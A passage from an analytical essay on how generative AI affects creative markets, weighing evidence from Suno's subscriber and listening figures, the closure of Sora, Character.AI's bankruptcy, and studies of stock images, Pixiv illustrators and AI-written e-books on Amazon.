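Some evidence suggests that creators do withdraw. In 2020 the free photography site Unsplash released 25,000 images for training commercial AI. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study by Staub, Peukert and colleagues that compared photographers whose images were included with similar photographers whose images were not. Those in the release afterwards uploaded about 40% fewer new images and were more likely to leave the site. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual users. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that on the illustration site Pixiv, uploads fell more among illustrators who drew characters from series flooded with AI images, such as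 Pokémon.

The Unsplash photographers gave their pictures away, so lost sales don't explain why they left. They also couldn't take back the images already in the release. Their reaction shows that training can reduce the supply of new work, which matters for an AI that needs new work regularly. It doesn't show that a platform would keep its prices low to avoid losing that supply.

It is uncertain how much new human work AI will continue to need, and economists often assume the answer. In *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024), AI becomes more useful as more people keep creating. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* concludes that no field of human work will disappear, because the first few works in any field are cheap to make and especially useful for training. Both results depend on how the papers' economic models tie AI to human work, and neither would follow if an AI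 could learn to write good ghost comedies without new ghost stories or comedies.

### A model in which payment brings more human work

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about paying creators. It has a great many creators, each with her own taste. A creator can make a work to that taste by hand, at some cost, or let an AI produce one for nothing. The AI's work lands somewhere at random, more often in the styles the AI favours, and the creator uploads it for everyone. A work's revenue is proportional to

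(p/q)^a

where p is the share of consumers who like that kind of work, q is the supply of such works as a share of the catalogue, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Take a as one half. If 10% of consumers like ghost comedies but only 2.5% of works are ghost comedies, p/q is 4 and each one earns twice as much as a work in a balanced market. If another style also has 10% of consumers but makes up 40% of the catalogue, each work in it earns half as much.

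Without intervention, creators overuse AI, making too many works in some styles and too few in niches. People then find less that they like, and the platform loses revenue. The platform can do better by sharing some of its revenue with certain creators, which encourages more of them to make valuable works by hand. It can base the payments on a work's characteristics and the rest of the catalogue, so it doesn't need to detect AI.

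The two models give different results because they describe different businesses and different payments. In Luo and colleagues' model, the platform sells generated stories itself. It pays L from those sales whether or not anyone reads her, so it doesn't need to keep her readers. In the other model, the platform needs a catalogue people want, so it pays for work that fills the gaps.

Luo and colleagues study a setting more relevant to personalised art, since their readers generate works for themselves. In the other model, AI works are uploads that anyone can see, and consumers can't make their own. If consumers could generate whatever the catalogue lacked, the niches would no longer be short of works, and the platform would have less reason to pay people to fill them.

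## What the markets for generated music, video and fiction show

Luo and colleagues had to assume how much people would give up for a story that suits them exactly. Markets offer some evidence, because millions of people have now had the chance to pay for generated songs, videos and stories and to decide whether to come back. But the figures are hard to interpret, because the same program can serve a parent who wants a birthday song and someone who wants to fill Spotify with background music, and companies usually count both as users.

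### Two million people pay for songs

Suno is the clearest case of people paying for generated work. In February 2026 Shulman announced that it had 2 million paying subscribers and that its subscription revenue was running at $300 million a year. More than 100 million people had tried it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. The Statesman's *AI music app Suno was worth $500 million in 2024* (2026) reports that the yearly revenue rate had been $50 million at the start of 2025 and $140 million that September. In June 2026 investors put in more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, over twice that of the previous November, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026).

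Later figures are almost the same. In July, *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026) again gave 2 million subscribers and $300 million. In late November, *AI音乐“寄生虫”Suno估值54亿美元 却遭唱片巨头90亿索赔* (CFi.CN, 2026) still put paying users at just over 2 million. Growth may have stalled after February, or reporters may be repeating the last numbers Suno released. Amy Wu Martin, whose firm Menlo Ventures led an earlier funding round, told Lazarus that Suno had grown fourfold since that round, which could refer to revenue, users or songs.

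Suno's users make about 7 million songs a day, roughly enough to match Spotify's whole catalogue every two weeks, according to an investor presentation described in Blunt Magazine's *Suno Users Create 7 Million Songs Per Day*. People disagree about what these songs are for.

Wu Martin thinks people make these songs for themselves. She makes songs for her son and calls this "single-player creation and consumption". Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, lists similar examples from Suno, including songs that families make out of group chats and songs that hospice patients leave for the people they love. Shulman (2026), in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, writes that most music on Suno is "deeply meaningful" to its makers and that they may never release it.

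Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, draws a much darker conclusion in *An open letter to Suno’s Mikey Shulman*. He divides Suno's $300 million in annual revenue by its 2 million subscribers and gets $150 each per year. The cheaper plan, Pro, costs $10 a month, or $120 a year, so he infers that a "hefty chunk" of subscribers pay $30 a month for Premier, which lets them make 2,000 songs a month. He suspects that many of them upload songs in bulk to streaming services and collect royalties on fake plays.

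### Checking the royalty theory

Suno's prices show how large that chunk could be. Let p be the share of subscribers on Premier. If everyone pays by the month, Pro costs $120 a year and Premier $360, so

120(1 − p) + 360p = 150

and p is 12.5%. Subscribers who pay for a whole year at once get a discount, to $96 and $288. If everyone does that, p is about 28%. So between an eighth and a little over a quarter of subscribers are on Premier, and they bring in between 30% and 54% of the revenue, assuming that subscriptions account for all of it. Ingham is right that Premier matters a great deal to Suno. But Premier also includes Suno Studio, a set of production tools, so many of these subscribers may be musicians.

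Uploads to streaming services are a better test. The French service Deezer uses software to detect AI-generated tracks, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. CFi.CN puts Suno's share of the AI music on streaming services at 93%, so about 84,000 of those tracks would come from Suno. People usually release a song on many services at once, so Deezer probably receives most of the songs they release. If so, only about 1.2% of the songs people make on Suno reach a streaming service.

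This is strong evidence that most Suno songs are not attempts to earn royalties. It is much weaker evidence about where Suno's money comes from, since a few heavy users could pay for a lot of subscriptions. At 84,000 a day, uploads come to about 2.5 million a month. If each uploader released 20 songs a month, there would be 125,000 uploaders, or 6% of subscribers. At 1,000 songs each, there would be 2,500. But if most uploaders released one or two songs, a majority of subscribers could be uploading, and most of those would be hobbyists who want their friends to find their music on Spotify.

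Suno says it doesn't depend on heavy users. According to TBPN Digest (2025), most users are people who love music but have never made it, and they pay at roughly the same rate as power users. These claims come from the company, which has an obvious interest in making them. They also don't quite answer Ingham, because Shulman describes power users in *Inside Suno, the AI Music App* (Yang, 2025) as people who spend hours perfecting a song, while someone farming royalties would want to spend as little time on each song as possible.

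### Less than one play per song

Even if most songs are personal, people may not listen to them much. The Statesman reports that in September 2025, Suno users were making about 7 million tracks and streaming 20 million minutes of music a day, which is less than three minutes for each track made. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that a song lasts three to three and a half minutes on average, so listening averaged less than one full play per song made.

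Suno also produces two versions of every song and trains its models on people's choices between them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). A user has to hear at least part of both versions to choose. If the 7 million includes both versions, each pair gets less than six minutes of listening, and people probably spend much of that time choosing. These figures would miss any listening that people do elsewhere after downloading songs. But it seems likely that people hear most Suno songs only once or twice, around the time they make them.

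This looks more like Kelly's private notebooks than the infinite loom. Suno users mostly make another song rather than replay a good one many times, which suggests they don't use it mainly as a source of music that fits their taste. Shulman's comparison with cooking fits these numbers fairly well, except that people usually eat the whole meal but often don't play the whole song.

Speed seems to be part of what people enjoy about Suno. Shulman told Yang that when a fault lengthened the wait for a song from 10 seconds to 13, users liked their songs less, even though the songs were just as good. So when users click "like", they are partly rating the experience of making the song.

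The time people spend on Suno is less certain. Blunt Magazine gives an average of 20 minutes per session, while *Suno’s AI Music Uploads Surpass Spotify’s Entire Catalog Every Two Weeks* gives 20 minutes per song, citing the same presentation. The per-session figure is more plausible. At 20 minutes per song, the 7 million songs made each day would take 140 million minutes to make, seven times the total time spent listening. The two totals should be much closer, because making a song on Suno consists largely of listening to drafts.

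### People who listen only to themselves

Some people listen mostly to generated music. C.C. Gong, also of Menlo Ventures, wrote that she had moved most of her listening to Suno because she was tired of Spotify's recommendations. O'Brien's *Nobody wants to tell me why* describes Suno users on Reddit who listen almost exclusively to their own songs. He contacted more than a dozen of them, and none would talk on the record, according to AI Directory. In public comments, some said their own songs suited their taste better. One reported thousands of plays a year on Last.fm, a site that records what people listen to.

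Luo and colleagues' model describes these people, who leave the catalogue because a generated work fits them better. If each of them played two hours of their own music a day on Suno, 20 million minutes a day would be enough for about 167,000 people, even if nobody else on Suno listened to anything. Nearly 100 million people had tried Suno by then, so at that rate fewer than one in 500 of them can have made this change, unless they mostly listened to downloads. The number could have risen since 2025, and the models have improved.

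*We're probably going to learn to live with AI music* (2026) reports that the science writer Deni Béchard listened only to his own Suno songs for most of a month, but he did it as an experiment, not necessarily because he preferred them. A similar trial with a few hundred ordinary listeners, followed by a month in which they could play whatever they liked, could help show whether people would keep choosing their own generated songs.

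Other Suno users share music with each other. TBPN Digest's *We're a consumer entertainment company, not an AI lab* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of songs on Suno are covers, remixes or other reworkings of songs already there. Plays are spread much more evenly than on Spotify, with no equivalent of Taylor Swift, because users like their own music as much as other people's. Zinstrel's *What If We're Wrong About Suno?* describes daily live-streamed listening parties, mostly of Suno songs, in communities with thousands of members. Someone who plays a song to forty people at a party is between a private listener and a musician with an audience. Amateur choirs and open-mic nights are similar, and they have never done much harm to professional singers.

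### Whether the subscribers stay

About 25% of Suno's subscribers remain after 30 days, according to Radio X, which reprints Billboard's account of the company's investor presentation. The presentation also gives weekly retention of 78% for subscribers and 39% for all users. The two subscriber figures are roughly consistent. A group that keeps 78% of its members each week has about 34% left after 30 days, and that would fall to 25% if people were a little more likely to leave in the first weeks.

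The 25% presumably describes new subscribers. If three-quarters of all subscribers had left every month during the winter of 2025–26, Suno would have needed more than a million new ones a month just to keep its total steady, and the total doubled in that time. Some people clearly stay much longer than a month. The best evidence would be how many of that first 25% are still paying after six months.

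According to the presentation, 350,000 lapsed users also return each week. That would make sense if people used Suno for occasions, making a song for a wedding in May and another for a friend's birthday in November. A subscription business would usually count such a person as a lost customer between the two, but they may be happy with both songs. Goldman doubts that the audience is large enough to justify Suno's valuation and asks whether using it could become a daily habit, like Spotify. A service for occasions could stay popular for decades and still take very little listening time away from human musicians.

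### What the download limits could reveal

On September 3, 2026, Suno began to limit how many songs people can take off its platform. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* sets out the change:

| Plan | Songs a subscriber can make | Downloads before | Downloads now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 a day | Not capped at seven | 7 in total, for personal use only |
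| Pro | 500 a month | No limit | 20 a month |
| Premier | 2,000 a month | No limit | 60 a month |

The numbers of songs come from Sacra. Subscribers can buy extra downloads, and Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio. Listening and sharing inside Suno remain unlimited on every plan, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) says the download limits will make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". Suno's rival Udio turned off downloads altogether after it settled with Universal Music.

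The download limits come close to testing Ingham's theory that royalty farmers were paying for much of Suno. They hardly affect a parent who plays a lullaby in the app, but Premier subscribers can now download only 3% of the songs the plan lets them generate. If Ingham is right, many royalty farmers should have cancelled in the autumn. Shulman predicted that the vast majority of users would not be affected.

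CFi.CN's figure for late November is still above 2 million, so there is no sign of a collapse so far. But that figure may be old, and the exemption for Suno Studio lets determined uploaders get round the limits. Suno also replaced all its models on September 9, which could have attracted or annoyed subscribers regardless of the limits. Uploads haven't visibly fallen either. Deezer still reported nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day in October, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), although uploaders had more than three weeks' notice of the limits and could have stocked up.

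### AI songs that anyone can play

Deezer's figures are better evidence about AI songs in the catalogue, which are not made for the person listening. The supply has grown very quickly:

| | AI tracks a day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Nearly 30,000 | About 20% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | About 44% |
| July 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

Listening to AI music has grown much less than uploads of it. AI music made up 0.5% of Deezer's streams according to MBI Deep Dives' *Music's AI Mess*, written soon after Suno's 2025 funding round. By April 2026 the share was between 1% and 3%, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), which also reports that up to 85% of AI music streams in 2025 were faked by the uploaders or people working for them. If 85% are also fake in 2026, genuine plays of AI music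 make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer's policies hold this number down. The service keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, labels them, and since October has let users exclude them completely (McKerrell, 2026, *Deezer will now let users fully exclude AI-generated music*). A human musician whom Deezer never recommended would also have few listeners. So the figures show how much AI music people find on their own, and a service that promoted it could probably get them to play much more.

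Still, if AI music had passionate fans, they would search for it. Moussallam, a researcher at Deezer, told Michigan Public (2025) that his team had wondered whether the uploads belonged to a new musical scene, or whether young people would switch to AI music. The team had found neither by August 2025, when about 70% of the streams were already fraudulent. Strohm thinks AI songs impressed people with their sound but didn't make them feel enough to return.

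A few AI songs have gained millions of listens. Shulman mentions a poet who, under the stage name Xania Monet, used Suno to set ten years of her poems to music and found a large audience. But her songs are closer to a songwriter's work than to music generated for one listener's taste.

Two million people pay to make songs with AI services such as Suno, but hardly anybody chooses to hear the songs that other people made with them. Quality can't explain the difference, because most of the songs come from the same program. People must be getting something from their own songs that strangers don't. It could be the fit with their taste, the pleasure of making something, or a personal subject, such as their dog. The low number of plays per song counts against fit as the main reason, since people should keep playing a song that fits their taste perfectly.

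### The rise and closure of Sora

OpenAI's Sora app looked like a test of whether the same would happen with video. It worked like TikTok, with an endless vertical feed, except that AI had generated every video. Users could scan their faces to put themselves into videos, and could let other people use their faces too. According to iAfrica, which cites estimates from the data company Appfigures, people downloaded the app about 3.3 million times in November 2025, its best month, and 1.1 million times in February 2026. In March, about six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. It closed the app on April 26 and scheduled developers' access to end on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026).

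The obvious explanation for Sora's shutdown is that people lost interest. Downloads fell by two-thirds in three months, and CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* cites a Wall Street Journal report of waning popularity. But downloads count new users, and an app that everyone already has gets few of them, so the fall is clearer evidence of fading curiosity than of existing users leaving.

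But Sora's users spent only an estimated $2.1 million on extra videos over the app's lifetime, an amount Suno earns in less than three days. The comparison overstates the difference in demand, because Suno mainly sells subscriptions, while Sora's users paid only for videos beyond the app's existing allowance.

The cost of computing made weak demand much harder to tolerate. OpenAI told CBS News that it was closing Sora "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the team would work on simulating the physical world for robots. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, that Sora used too much computing power. At Google's lower price of $0.07 a second, a ten-second clip costs 70 cents. Sora's entire income from purchases would have paid for 3 million such clips, less than one for each person who downloaded the app in November. OpenAI's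 costs surely differed from Google's prices, but they would have to be many times lower for purchases to cover them.

Songs are far cheaper to generate than video. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno's models are "pretty small", and Blunt Magazine reports that the company spent a little over $32 million on computing between January 2024 and its presentation in late 2025. By then its revenue rate was several times that. Suno can therefore afford users who make ten silly songs and leave, whereas each such user costs a video app a significant amount.

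A third explanation is that people came to Sora for famous characters, and rules limited what they could make with them. Users made videos of Mario, Naruto and Pikachu, and of dead celebrities such as Robin Williams, whose daughter publicly asked them to stop. OpenAI temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made some that it called disrespectful. Fans already care about a famous character, which isn't true of a newly invented one, so it is plausible that the limits made Sora less fun.

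In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license characters from its own films, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars* for use in Sora, though not actors' faces or voices, according to PYMNTS. Three months later OpenAI closed Sora, and the deal ended before any money changed hands. If a lack of famous characters had been the app's main problem, OpenAI would have had a good reason to keep it open until Disney's arrived. The closure suggests that OpenAI expected other uses of its computers to be worth more than Sora, even with Disney's characters.

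We can't learn much from this about videos made for one person. Sora's users mostly scrolled through a shared feed, so a popular clip was a catalogue work like any other short video. The videos people made of themselves and their friends were more personal, and users might have kept some of them for years. To learn whether people valued those videos, we would need to know how many they watched again after the first day and how many they never posted. The closure is good evidence that a TikTok made entirely by AI wasn't viable at 2026 prices, but it is weak evidence against people designing their own films after work, as the Monash viewer does.

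### Feeds, story worlds and talking characters

Meta's Vibes is even less personal. Meta describes it as a place to "create and share short-form, AI-generated videos". In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) describes opening the Meta AI app and landing directly in the feed, where a mouse was breakdancing to "Party Rock Anthem". The video had 1,000 likes and 12 comments, most of which made no sense. People who download the app for its chatbot therefore see Vibes whether they meant to or not, so a large audience would be poor evidence that they wanted generated video. Zuckerberg's forecast of content made for each user would require a feed that showed Dorn different videos from everyone else.

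Kaon AI is trying something much closer to art made for one person's taste, with story worlds for individual viewers. The $60 million it has raised shows that investors, though not necessarily viewers, find the argument about taste mismatch persuasive. Investors were also optimistic enough about Sora for Disney to promise a billion dollars.

Large companies are adding personalized parts to works that people already share. In July 2026 the makers of *Fortnite* began giving people who build worlds in the game a tool for creating characters that talk. The builder describes a character, which then answers each player differently instead of giving everyone the same scripted lines, as in older games. Two friends can each have a private conversation with the same shopkeeper and still compare notes. Spotify has agreed with Universal Music to let subscribers make AI covers and remixes of some artists'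 songs, according to Reuters. Such products may spread faster than fully private works because they keep nearly all of what people enjoy about shared ones. They also cost less, since a game company, for example, only has to generate the dialogue and can reuse the rest of the game.

### Role-play as fiction for one reader

Generated fiction for one person found a large audience as role-play, a form that few of the forecasters had in mind. On a service such as Character.AI, the user picks or invents a character and writes to it, the model answers as that character, and a story develops through the exchange. Each story is unique to its user because every line depends on what that user has just written.

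Role-play avoids two problems that Joan had with her story about the night bus. She had to know what she wanted before she asked, and a system had to guess the rest from her four ratings. In role-play, she could start with a driver and a passenger, see where it went, and change direction whenever she got bored. Most of the fun is in typing answers to the passenger, so what Luo and colleagues call her prompting effort, κ, could even be negative. A published novel can't respond to what she types, so it can't compete with this directly, and role-play may take more time from games and group chats than from books.

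Investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion. On October 12, 2026, it announced bankruptcy after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of that valuation. A court still has to approve the sale. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will keep running.

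The bankruptcy shows that a popular product of this kind can be a bad business. Nobody can check the stories before users read them, so the company has to rely on software to notice when one is going badly wrong. But the bankruptcy doesn't prove that people don't want personal fiction. A buyer evidently thinks enough users will stay to be worth $32 million, and anyone bidding for a company with Character.AI's legal history would offer less than its audience alone might justify.

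Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company says that adults' data will move to the new owner, but that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. Unlike someone who reads a published romance, someone who co-writes one with a chatbot leaves a detailed record of what they were thinking. That record makes the next story easier to personalise, but it also gives some people a good reason not to start writing with a chatbot at all.

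Many people use Character.AI for company as much as for fiction. A lonely person who talks to the same character every night may not think of those conversations as a story. Even complete figures for time spent on Character.AI would therefore overstate the demand for fiction, unless researchers could separate the two uses. Users themselves might find that difficult.

The figures below come from different dates and mix company statements with outside estimates, so they allow only rough comparisons.

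| | Time spent | Coming back | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs people make on Suno | About 20 minutes a session; under 3 minutes of listening for each song made | About 25% of subscribers remain after 30 days; 350,000 lapsed users return each week | $300 million a year from 2 million subscribers |
| AI songs on Deezer | 1–3% of streams, most of them probably fraudulent | No new scene or switch by young people as of August 2025 | Included in the ordinary subscription |
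| Videos on Sora | – | Monthly downloads fell by two-thirds between November and February | $2.1 million in purchases over the app's life |
| Role-play on Character.AI | – | The company says the service will continue under a new owner | Winning bid of just over $32 million, against an earlier valuation above $1 billion |

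## How generated works change what creators earn

Two million people can pay for generated songs without costing any musician money, provided they go on paying for other music as before. Creators lose only if generated works change what people spend elsewhere, or how much of that spending reaches each creator. A creator's income over a year is roughly

income = M × s + E − C

M is the money people spend on finished works of the kind the creator makes, and s is her share of it. E is what she earns from things a model can't generate, such as concerts. C is the cost of making her work.

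Generated works can change all four terms. If listeners cancel their music subscriptions because they make their own songs, M falls, which is substitution. If more works compete for the same money, s falls, which is dilution. AI tools may reduce C for the creators who use them. E may rise if people with plentiful cheap recordings spend more on concerts. Substitution and dilution can overlap. For example, when a magazine buys an AI-made picture instead of a photograph, it substitutes one for the other and also reduces the photographer's share of the market.

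### What play counts leave out

Streaming services commonly divide subscription money through a pro-rata pool, which pays each track according to its share of all plays:

payment = pool × (plays of the track ÷ plays of all tracks)

Take a service that has €100 million to divide after keeping its own cut. The table shows five situations, each on its own.

| Situation | AI tracks' share of plays | AI uploaders get | Human creators get |
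|---|---|---|---|
| No AI music | 0% | €0 | €100m |
| AI tracks get 2% of plays | 2% | €2m | €98m |
| The service removes 85% of those AI plays as fraudulent | 0.3% | €0.3m | €99.7m |
| 5% of subscribers leave to generate their own music | 0% | €0 | €95m |
| 5% of subscribers generate half their music but keep paying | 0% | €0 | €100m |

The 2% and 85% figures are close to what Deezer has reported. In this example, human creators lose about 16 times as much money from subscribers leaving as from genuine plays of AI tracks. But AI's share of plays stays at zero, so a researcher who looked only at that share would conclude that AI had not harmed musicians.

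In the last row, the 5% of listeners who generate half their music keep their subscriptions, so they put as much into the pool as before. Total plays fall by 2.5%, so each remaining play earns slightly more. Human creators as a group lose nothing, but money moves between them. If all of an artist's listeners belong to that 5%, her plays halve and her pay falls by almost half, while artists with more loyal listeners gain a little.

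C.C. Gong, one of Suno's investors, remarked that she had moved most of her listening to Suno. Ingham takes this as an admission that Suno replaces Spotify. It clearly replaced some of her listening time, but whether it took money from musicians as a group depends on whether she cancelled her streaming subscription. On free services funded by advertising, listening less can reduce musicians' income without any cancellation, because people hear fewer adverts.

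Cancellations can't have cost much so far. Spotify has 751 million users, according to Ingham, so it would have lost less than 0.3% of them even if all 2 million Suno subscribers had left. The share of revenue lost would have been larger, because many Spotify users don't pay. Streaming services could measure the loss by asking people who cancel whether they now generate their own music.

### A marketplace that let AI images in

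Some of the best evidence on what happens when AI and human works are sold together comes from stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists use. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest stock image marketplaces in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. Customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. All images cost the same, and the artist gets 33% of the net price, so an artist who sells fewer images earns less.

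In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, and it began accepting them about six months later. It still banned AI images of real brands for legal reasons. This let Goldberg and Lam compare searches where AI images could appear, such as "tennis ball", with searches where they couldn't, such as "Starbucks". They estimated the effect of AI by subtracting the change in the branded markets from the change in the unbranded ones, which removes the effects of anything that influenced the whole marketplace. The data cover 1,841 search terms and 3.3 million images by about 62,000 artists.

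Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives updated results:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

For every 100 images that sold before, about 182 now sell, of which 72 are by human artists and 110 are AI-generated. Human sales fell by 28, so roughly one AI sale in four replaced a human one. This is an approximation, because Goldberg estimated each percentage separately, but it suggests that most AI images met a demand that human artists had not been meeting at that price.

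The human artists who stayed seem to have sold about as many images each as the average artist did before, since sales and the number of active artists fell by almost the same percentage. But they may still have lost sales, because Goldberg's results suggest that the weaker artists left. If the 29% who left had been selling half the average, the rest would have been selling about 20% more than the average, and falling to the average would have cut each artist's sales by about a sixth.

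Some artists cut back before the competition arrived. Goldberg and Lam estimate that artists published about 14% fewer images made without AI in the six months after the announcement. The effect of AI also varied with the size of the market. It increased sales most in searches for niche subjects, where customers had previously had little choice, and AI images came to make up almost all new production in those niches. Buyers with unusual needs therefore gained the most, and human artists who had specialised in serving them were the most exposed.

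Customers might also stop buying stock images and generate their own. Goldberg and Lam think this is less likely in this market than in others, because businesses pay the marketplace partly to be sure they can use an image legally. Someone who wants a picture for a bedroom wall doesn't have that reason to pay, so people choosing art for themselves could be much more likely to switch to generating their own.

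### Illustrators and their fans

Pixiv's visitors choose pictures for themselves. They can look at illustrations for free, and illustrators earn money from those who pay for a monthly subscription or commission a picture. Kim and colleagues studied what happened on the site after October 2022, when the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at Japanese-style art.

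Researchers compared illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv. A comic's characters need to look the same in every panel, which AI generators did badly at the time. In November 2022, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations on the site but only 4% of new comics. Uploads by illustrators who didn't use AI fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The drop was 14.3% among those who linked to a website where fans could pay them, which suggests that expected income was part of the reason. The most productive 1% reduced their uploads disproportionately.

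Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks each. Bookmarks matter because illustrators have to attract viewers before they can turn them into paying supporters. The most exposed illustrators responded by avoiding subjects popular with AI users and drawing characters from more series. For example, someone who had drawn only Pokémon might add Naruto. Fewer than 0.5% of established creators switched to AI. If AI users earned anything on Pixiv, most of it probably went to newcomers.

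Kim and colleagues attribute much of the decline to competition from AI pictures that other people posted. But anyone could use NovelAI for as little as $10 a month, so some fans were presumably making pictures for themselves. They would probably have chosen the same popular characters that flooded Pixiv, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The data end in early 2023 and cover uploads and bookmarks rather than income, so illustrators' loss of income could be larger or smaller than 10%.

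### More books, and less money for each

Books are the clearest case of dilution. The number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Amazon disputes that the growth was that large but wouldn't share its own figures, according to an article quoted by FlowingData (2026).

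These estimates come from *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026). Reimers and Waldfogel sampled more than 330,000 of the 10 million e-books that Amazon had released since 2020, and used the number of customer ratings to measure how widely people read each one. They also ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 titles. The software found AI text in almost none of the books from 2022, 30% of those from 2023, 45% from 2024 and over 60% during 2025.

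Few people read most of these books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the benefit to readers by about 7% in 2025, a small gain for such a large increase in titles. In the simplest version of this kind of model, the benefit that readers get from a set of books is proportional to

ln(1 + Σe^δ)

where δ is a book's quality, measured by how much people want it. A book with a δ of 0 adds 1 to the sum, and a book with a δ of −5 adds less than 0.007. It takes about 148 of the worse books to add as much as one of the better ones. A reader like Joan therefore gains little from another hundred thousand books that hardly anyone wants. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, a retitled version of the same paper, describe the gain as only modest.

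Reimers and Waldfogel also examined all 479,000 books published in eight subcategories since 2008. Authors who had been publishing before language models arrived released more books after 2023, and their output of books without AI stayed stable. The researchers conclude that AI hasn't displaced these authors. But they counted books rather than earnings, and an author can publish just as many books while earning less from each.

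In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed daily Amazon sales, supplied by a major publisher, for 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, mostly romance, fantasy and crime. They obtained the full text of every novel and used software to check it for AI writing. Novels in which the software flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of the titles but brought in 11.3% of the revenue. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

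Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise that the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so the average novel's revenue fell by more than half. This comparison exaggerates the effect of AI because the sample contains only novels released from January 2023 onwards. In the first quarter all of them were new, and by 2026 most were months or years old. Novels usually sell best when they are new, so average revenue would have fallen even if nobody had used AI.

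A better comparison uses each novel's revenue up to 90 days after its release. From 2023's novels to 2025's, average revenue fell in six of eight genres. Among novels with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so low-earning AI novels don't fully explain the decline. For these novels, it rose 35% in the remaining genre group, which includes fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, and where AI had spread latest and least.

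Subscriptions seem to have made things worse for human authors. Kindle Unlimited lets readers borrow as many books as they like for a monthly fee and pays authors from a shared pool, much as streaming services pay musicians. Novels without AI had a larger share of revenue than novels with substantial AI text, but their lead was 8.4 percentage points smaller in genres where more novels were on Kindle Unlimited. One would expect this if AI novels were diluting the pool, although these genres also differ in other ways.

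Even the comparison of new releases could overstate the decline. If some successful authors began using AI in 2024, their later novels would no longer count as human-written, and the average for novels without AI would fall even if no author had lost a sale. Following the same authors over time, and separating those who never used AI, would show how much of the decline comes from authors selling less. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that their results show an association and don't prove that AI caused the decline.

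The two book studies are compatible. If an author publishes three novels a year instead of two and each earns a quarter less, her income rises by 12.5%, but she writes 50% more. She would notice the lower pay per novel most, while researchers could conclude that she was thriving or in trouble, depending on whether they counted her books or measured the revenue from each.

A small group of authors who used AI heavily benefited. Of the 385 authors who released more novels after their first with substantial AI text, 287 increased their monthly output. Readers spent $1.7 million, before Amazon took its share, on eight AI novels under the most successful author's name. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a writer known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. That averages about 250 copies per novel, which would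 be poor sales for someone who took a year to write one.

None of the novels disclosed whether they contained AI text, so readers couldn't easily avoid it. Those readers were also choosing from a catalogue, and personalised fiction would affect authors differently. If a reader generated all her bedtime reading and cancelled Kindle Unlimited, the pool of money shared among its authors would shrink, but no AI novel would appear in the sales rankings.

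### Who keeps the savings from cheaper work

AI can also help creators by making their own work cheaper to produce. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) cites an Adobe survey in which 86% of 16,000 creators used generative AI. Adobe sells such tools, and it may have counted small tasks like removing a lamp post from a photograph. Writers appear more divided. In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, cited by Reimers and Waldfogel, 45% used AI to assist their work and 48% neither used it nor planned to.

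Making pictures faster doesn't necessarily raise a creator's income. An illustrator who charges €200 for a picture that takes ten hours earns €800 in a 40-hour week. If AI cuts the time to four hours, she can make ten pictures a week, but competition from illustrators using the same tools might halve the price to €100. She would then earn €1,000 if ten customers want a picture, but only €600 if six do. Whether she gains depends mainly on how many more people commission pictures when the price falls.

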